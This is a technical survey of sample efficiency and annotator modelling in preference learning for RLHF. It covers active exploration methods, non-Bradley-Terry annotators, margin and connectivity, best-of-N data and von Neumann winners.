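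The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also distinguishes the measured result from the extrapolation. It notes that the study depends on one simulated annotator. This annotator is as consistent as a single judge and answers exactly by the formula that the learner assumes. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge much larger than Gemma so that its choices would be too complex for the smaller model to copy easily. This makes the test harder but doesn't add human disagreement.

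Because the same Gemini-based model supplies the labels and the final score, the experiment can't detect over-optimization relative to human preferences. If the model rates a certain style higher than people do, a policy that quickly learns to use that style gets a higher win rate. More efficient exploration may find such errors sooner.

No replication with human annotators appears to have been published as of October 2026. Some older evidence suggests that the result may not transfer to other settings. In the 2017 robot experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement among three reward models did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks, even with scripted labels. The Gemma ensemble is much larger and includes fixed random networks, but no experiment has tested these differences separately to see which matters.

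### Smaller gains in other studies

Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold, on narrower sets of prompts. This agrees with the two- to threefold savings from optimal designs, although APO's film-review result is at least eightfold. APO's figure is for the accuracy of a reward model, while the Gemma figure is for the policy. Multipliers also depend on the size of the run, because two curves with different slopes move apart as the number of labels grows.

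*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten recent papers on choosing comparisons for language models and notes that several adapt D-optimal design.

A later 2026 method, DEPO, makes the policy itself explore. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the DPO objective. The bonus is proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z), so it is larger when earlier comparisons poorly cover a pair's feature difference. V is now built from the language model's internal representations, compressed to 512 features. The experiments used the same Llama 3 model, preference model and three rounds as the SE-POPO experiments.

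| Method, after three rounds | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 |

DEPO's lead over POPO is at most 1.5 points in any column, with reported uncertainties of about half a point. On held-out prompts, DEPO leads iterative DPO by 1.6 points. Iterative DPO gained 5.9 points in its last round, so at that pace it would close the gap in about a quarter of a round. If every round uses the same number of comparisons, DEPO saves roughly a tenth of the total.

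This is far from tenfold, but DPO in this test already collects fresh responses in each round, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit of collecting responses online. DEPO can also change its questions only three times, whereas the Gemma algorithm can do so about 300 times by the time it reaches 20,000 choices. And DEPO doesn't select from 120 candidate pairs for each prompt, as the Gemma algorithm does.

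DEPO did better on programming problems, where a program compared two solutions by how many tests they passed. It solved 18.8% of the medium problems, compared with 15.2% for the next-best method and 3.8% for the starting model. On hard problems, it beat XPO by only 0.3 points.

The theory behind DEPO doesn't support a large reduction in the number of comparisons. After T comparisons, the total shortfall in win rate is at most of order d√T, times a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the weight vector, plus a term for the number of candidate reward functions. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that replaces d with √(d/γ), where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the features. Apart from logarithms, this second bound is never better than the first, although they present it as an improvement when coverage is good. They assume that feature differences have length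 at most 1, which limits γ to at most 1/d and makes √(d/γ) at least d.

### Asking people in real time

People take longer to answer than a simulated annotator, which responds immediately. Kaufmann and colleagues mention this delay, interface design and the variability of human judgements as possible reasons why so many RLHF studies use simulated feedback.

The Gemma algorithm needs about 313 batches of 64 to reach 20,000 choices. If distributing the questions, collecting the answers and updating the model takes an hour per batch, the whole process takes about eight weeks of eight-hour working days. Offline training doesn't have to wait for model updates between batches, so any number of annotators can label its 200,000 pairs at once. However, the 180,000 extra labels would take 3,000 hours at one minute each and cost $45,000 at $15 an hour. The Gemma algorithm saves more money when the judges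 are better paid, such as doctors or programmers.

As one compromise, the learner could keep ten batches in circulation and update whenever one comes back. The answers would then concern a policy up to 640 choices old, which is still much fresher than in periodic training. The Gemma experiment didn't test delayed answers. Another compromise is to use larger batches, which reduce the number of rounds. The learner then selects more pairs before seeing any answers, however, and many of those pairs may address the same uncertainty. An optimal design can avoid this by choosing pairs that address different uncertainties.

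Periodic training takes eight rounds to collect 200,000 choices. Each round starts again from the original model and trains on all the data so far, so the eight rounds process about 900,000 choices in total. Shorter periods work better but increase this total further. Small updates after every batch avoid the repeated processing, but training can then collapse, so it needs something like the nudge.

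Comparisons chosen for one reward model may also be harder to reuse for another. The summarization project used its first labels to train four generations of reward models. The Gemma algorithm chooses pairs to reduce one reward model's uncertainty about one policy's responses, and a later model may be uncertain about different pairs. Asghari and colleagues did not test whether a new model could learn as quickly from the 20,000 comparisons their algorithm selected.

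## Annotators who do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The simulated annotator in the Gemma experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and nearly all the bounds on the number of comparisons assume that people do too. When people don't, the fitted reward usually still converges as comparisons accumulate, but what it converges to depends on which pairs they compare.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies this limit. The fit converges to the reward function that minimizes the average KL divergence between the true share of people who prefer the first response in a pair and the share the function predicts. The average weights each pair by how often people compare it. If every response can have its own reward, each response's predicted number of wins at this limit equals its actual number. The limits in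 the next three examples come from solving these equations.

In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, while leaving the limit unchanged. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the error in the fitted rewards from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted vote shares fell only from 10 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with Bradley-Terry annotators it fell from 6.9 to 2.8.

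### A preference cycle

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to equal rewards for all three. It then predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, which is 20 points off, and more comparisons don't remove this error.

If eight out of ten comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs get one each, the fit in the limit puts A 0.68 above B, with C halfway between. It now ranks A above C and C above B, although 70% of people disagree with each of these rankings. If people had mostly compared B with C, the fit would have ranked B highest.

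*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states a general test. A reward can reproduce the vote shares only if their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), sum to zero around every loop of responses. In this example the sum is 3 × 0.85, or about 2.5. Vote shares can also fail the test when the majorities form no cycle, for instance if 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C.

Real votes also fail the test, but only slightly. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Scores could not represent 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated Bradley-Terry votes (p = 0.008). After a rough correction for sampling noise, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, while the cycle above has a misfit of 0.12 bits, about 90 times as much. The evidence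 weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Each model's votes also combine many prompts and voters, which can mask larger cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose 60% of annotators value A four units above B and the other 40% value it four units below. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, but in the pooled data 59.6% of votes go to A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.39, about half the average gap of 0.8. Collecting more votes only brings the fitted gap closer to 0.39.

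If the groups have exactly opposite rewards for every response, and people compare all pairs equally often, the fit at least recovers the majority's order. It may not if the groups agree about some responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to both B and C, the other 40% prefer both B and C to A, and 90% of each group prefer B to C. The fitted rewards then converge to 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though 60% of people prefer A to B.

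This is because the fit ranks responses by their average share of the vote against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda score. B scores 0.65, A scores 0.60 and C scores 0.25. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Zermelo and notes that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate, which may not be what a developer wants.

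The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. A would rank first if C were removed. Adding a paraphrase of C would raise B's score to 0.73 and leave A's at 0.60. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce such near-duplicates.

Many developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the rule again. In this example, B still ranks first with three annotators per pair, but A ranks first with five. Extra comparisons can resolve the disagreement only if developers record who gave each answer, so that they can fit the groups separately.

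### Careless answers at a fixed rate

If annotators pick at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share preferring the better response is 0.9σ(g) + 0.05, where g is the true reward gap.

| True gap | Share without careless answers | Share with 10% careless | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
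| 6 | 99.75% | 94.8% | 2.90 |

The fitted reward gap never exceeds ln 19 ≈ 2.94, however large the true gap is. More votes don't fix this, but for a single pair the fitted order is still correct.

Even the order of the fitted rewards depends on which pairs people compare. For example, responses A, B, C and D might have true rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards keep the right order but span 4.1 units instead of 6. If they compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C, the fit puts A 2.90 above D. It also puts B 1.68 above C and C 1.68 above D, which places B 3.36 above D. B therefore ranks above A, although A's true reward is two units higher.

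Of the three departures, carelessness is the easiest to correct, because the model can include a rate of careless answers, as Christiano and colleagues' did. If the assumed rate is right, the fitted rewards converge to the true rewards as more data are added. Engineers can estimate the rate from pairs with an obvious answer, since nearly all wrong answers on those pairs are careless.

### Margin and connectivity

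Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, some datasets need far more comparisons than others. Pukdee and colleagues explain the difference by margin, which is a pair's true reward gap, and connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs represent the pairs on which the reward will be tested.

Two candidate reward functions can assign different reward gaps to the same pair of items. Connectivity, λ, is the mean squared difference between their gaps on the compared pairs divided by the mean squared difference on the test pairs, minimized over all choices of the two functions. If λ is 0.01, the mean squared difference can be a hundred times as large on the test pairs as on the compared pairs. For a fixed list of items, λ corresponds to the eigenvalue λ₂ of the comparison graph.

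Low connectivity leaves large errors in the fitted gaps, and a large margin makes those errors harmless. Suppose the mean squared error of the gaps on the test pairs is 0.01, and 90% of those pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5. An error of 0.5 or more can occur on at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of pairs, so the fit orders at least 86% of them correctly. In general, for any threshold k,

pairwise accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · complexity/(k²λ),

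where D is a constant and the complexity term typically shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons. Under this formula, halving λ quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and halving the margins multiplies it by 16. The large-sample theory for linear rewards gives factors of only two and four, so the formula is better at identifying what matters than at predicting a count.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four linear scoring layers for Llama 3.1, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested the four resulting reward models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. They treated the choices of a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project as correct.

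| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity, in ten-thousandths | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, which explains their low connectivity to general questions. SHP does better than both despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than Anthropic's data even though it has a quarter of the connectivity.

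### Pairs made from the best of N responses

Developers often have a model write N responses, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses margin and connectivity to work out which value of N is best.

The analysis starts with a simpler variant, in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the model, so the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. The resulting data always fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. If any single response is rare, a response that is better than a share F of the model's output has a reward of (N − 1) ln F plus a constant. This reward ranks all responses correctly,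 but the differences in reward depend on N and F, not on how much better one response is than another.

The table shows the trade-off for this variant.

| N | Margin between the 90th and 50th percentile | Share of comparisons within the worse half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.59 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.0008% |

A larger N widens the margins, but almost every comparison involves one of the best responses, so the data contain little information about how the others rank. A large N should therefore be better when comparisons are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In simulations, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more comparisons, and with 131,072 it outperformed N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

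In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter as many pairs, but finding the best of 16 responses is more work than choosing between two. Pukdee and colleagues state that a tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament needs N − 1 comparisons, so people would have to make 30,720 choices to label the 2,048 pairs, nearly four times as many as for the 8,192 pairs. The larger N saves labour only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

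The margin between two responses also depends on the model that writes them, because it grows with the share of that model's output that falls between them in quality. For a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

### Annotators with limited attention

An even split of votes can mean that two responses are equally good or that people missed the difference. Xing models this by writing the probability of preferring A as σ(b + a·g). Here g is the difference in quality people would see after careful study, a is how much attention they pay to the pair, and b represents a habit such as favouring longer answers.

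If b is zero and a is known, identifying the better response with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least about 3.24/(a·g)² votes.

| True gap | Attention a | Share preferring A | Minimum votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 81 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 55% | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 8,100 |

We can't tell the first row from the second using the votes, because the votes depend only on the product a·g. A Bradley-Terry fit assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2, although in the second, one answer may contain a serious error that few people noticed.

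In the last row, a tenfold drop in attention raises the minimum a hundredfold. Votes made with so little attention are nearly random and carry almost no information about the reward. With a = 0.1 and gaps that typically vary by one unit, a vote has about one bit of entropy but conveys only about 0.002 bits about the gap. Xing proves a similar limit for picking the right reward function from a list, which holds even if the learner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Doubling people's attention, for example by giving them more time or pointing out possible errors, helps about as much as collecting four times as many votes.

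Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but B's advantage over C is much easier to see. The votes are 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C, and 88% for B over C, so the fit puts B first. The two groups above produced almost the same percentages, and the fit put B first there too. We therefore can't tell from votes alone whether people disagree about A or agree about it but rarely notice its merits.

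The size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. This implies a 36-fold difference in the number of votes needed for close pairs. Response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not, which is consistent with the theory of timed votes for a single pair.

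### Does any misfit raise the count to n²?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), makes a much stronger claim about ranking n items with unrelated rewards. Let Δ be the smallest reward gap between two items, and γ the largest difference between a true vote share and the Bradley-Terry prediction. According to the thesis, ranking takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons when γ = 0, and any γ above zero raises this to the order of n²/γ².

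With 100 items, Δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, the first formula gives 184,000 comparisons. The second gives 1.6 million for γ = 0.08, which is in the range Guo infers for real annotators, and 100 trillion for γ = 0.00001. So the theorem requires more comparisons as annotators come closer to following the model.

This can't be right for small γ. If the rewards span five units and γ is 0.00001, replacing Bradley-Terry annotators with the imperfect ones changes any method's chance of success with 184,000 comparisons by less than four percentage points, so a method that works with Bradley-Terry annotators also works with the imperfect ones.

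The proof contains several errors. The version in the appendix derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²) comparisons and then equates it with n²/γ². For n = 100 and γ = 0.08, the two expressions equal about 180 and 1.6 million. The appendix also says that the n log n count still holds when γ is below Δ/n, which contradicts the claim about any γ above zero.

The argument in the main text counts a factor of n twice. Only about 4/n of random comparisons include at least one item from a given pair of neighbours in the ranking, and there are n − 1 such pairs. But the same comparisons provide information about all these pairs, so the two factors shouldn't be multiplied. Using the thesis's own limit on the information per comparison would also give a count proportional to γ², not 1/γ².

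Shah and Wainwright show that counting wins can find the top k of n items with on the order of n log n comparisons, for a fixed gap in win rates, without assuming that annotators follow Bradley-Terry or any other model.

Those results are about ranking items by win rate, whereas Guo aims to rank them by hidden reward. A large misfit can make that ranking impossible to recover. With a reward gap of 0.05, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better item gets 51.2% of votes, but a misfit of 0.08 can lower its share to 43%. Even unlimited votes on the pair would then not show which item has the higher hidden reward, so a count of n² would be too low.

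In Guo's simulations, the number of comparisons grows as n², where n is the number of items. At γ = 0.01, it rises from 15,329 for 100 items to 387,241 for 500, about 25 times as many comparisons for five times as many items. But two list lengths are too few to establish that the same growth holds for every kind of departure from the Bradley-Terry model.

### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* (Sun et al.) argues that the model needn't be exactly true, because a reward that orders responses correctly can be enough. For example, a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score uses only the order. The best-of-N result supports this argument, since the learned reward there has the right order but an arbitrary scale. Careless answers also leave the order correct if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly.

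Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, with rewards learned from best-of-N pairs and a penalty strength of 1, the optimal policy under the penalty raises the odds of a response at the 90th percentile over one at the 50th by a factor of 1.8 when N = 2 and about 6,700 when N = 16. Engineers can correct for a change of scale by adjusting the penalty, but not for a distortion that shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Careless answers cause this kind of distortion, shrinking a gap of 6 by half and a gap of 1 by a tenth. Such distortions can also change which of two random policies has the higher average reward.

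The argument doesn't help when preferences form a cycle, which has no correct order, or when groups of annotators disagree, since the correct order then depends on how a developer weighs each group.

### Learning preferences without a reward

The alternative is to fit a general preference function, a model that takes two responses and directly predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It can represent cycles and any pattern of pooled votes.

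For a fixed list of responses, learning a separate preference probability for each pair takes many more comparisons than learning rewards. A hundred responses have 99 free rewards but 4,950 preference probabilities. When the responses are about equally good, 19,600 comparisons determine each reward to within about 0.1, which corresponds to an error of 3.5 percentage points in a vote share. Measuring every pair separately to the same accuracy takes 990,000 comparisons. The count grows like n² instead of n because the learner no longer assumes a model that links the pairs.

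Shared structure reduces the number of comparisons needed. The earlier argument for choosing from a finite list of reward functions uses only the vote probabilities, so it also applies to preference functions. With a million candidates, one of them true, about 13,000 comparisons bring the typical error down to five percentage points with 95% confidence. A richer class of functions needs more data. For responses with 100 features, a linear reward has 100 weights, while a function that gives every pair of features its own weight has 4,950.

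Without a reward, the best policy is usually defined as the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. One always exists if policies can choose responses at random. In the cycle where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time.

The von Neumann winner can differ sharply from the policy that maximizes a fitted reward. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A has the highest fitted reward. The von Neumann winner chooses C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, because C beats A and only B beats C.

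As with SE-POPO, the number of comparisons needed does not grow exponentially with the reward gaps. If no predicted share is off by more than e, the policy calculated from the predictions wins at least 50% − e of the time against any opponent. But the data must cover the responses that strong opponents would give.

In the example with two groups, the von Neumann winner always gives A, which 60% of people like most and 40% like least. The fitted reward instead favours B, the compromise. More comparisons make either choice more certain, but a developer still has to decide which definition of "best" to use.
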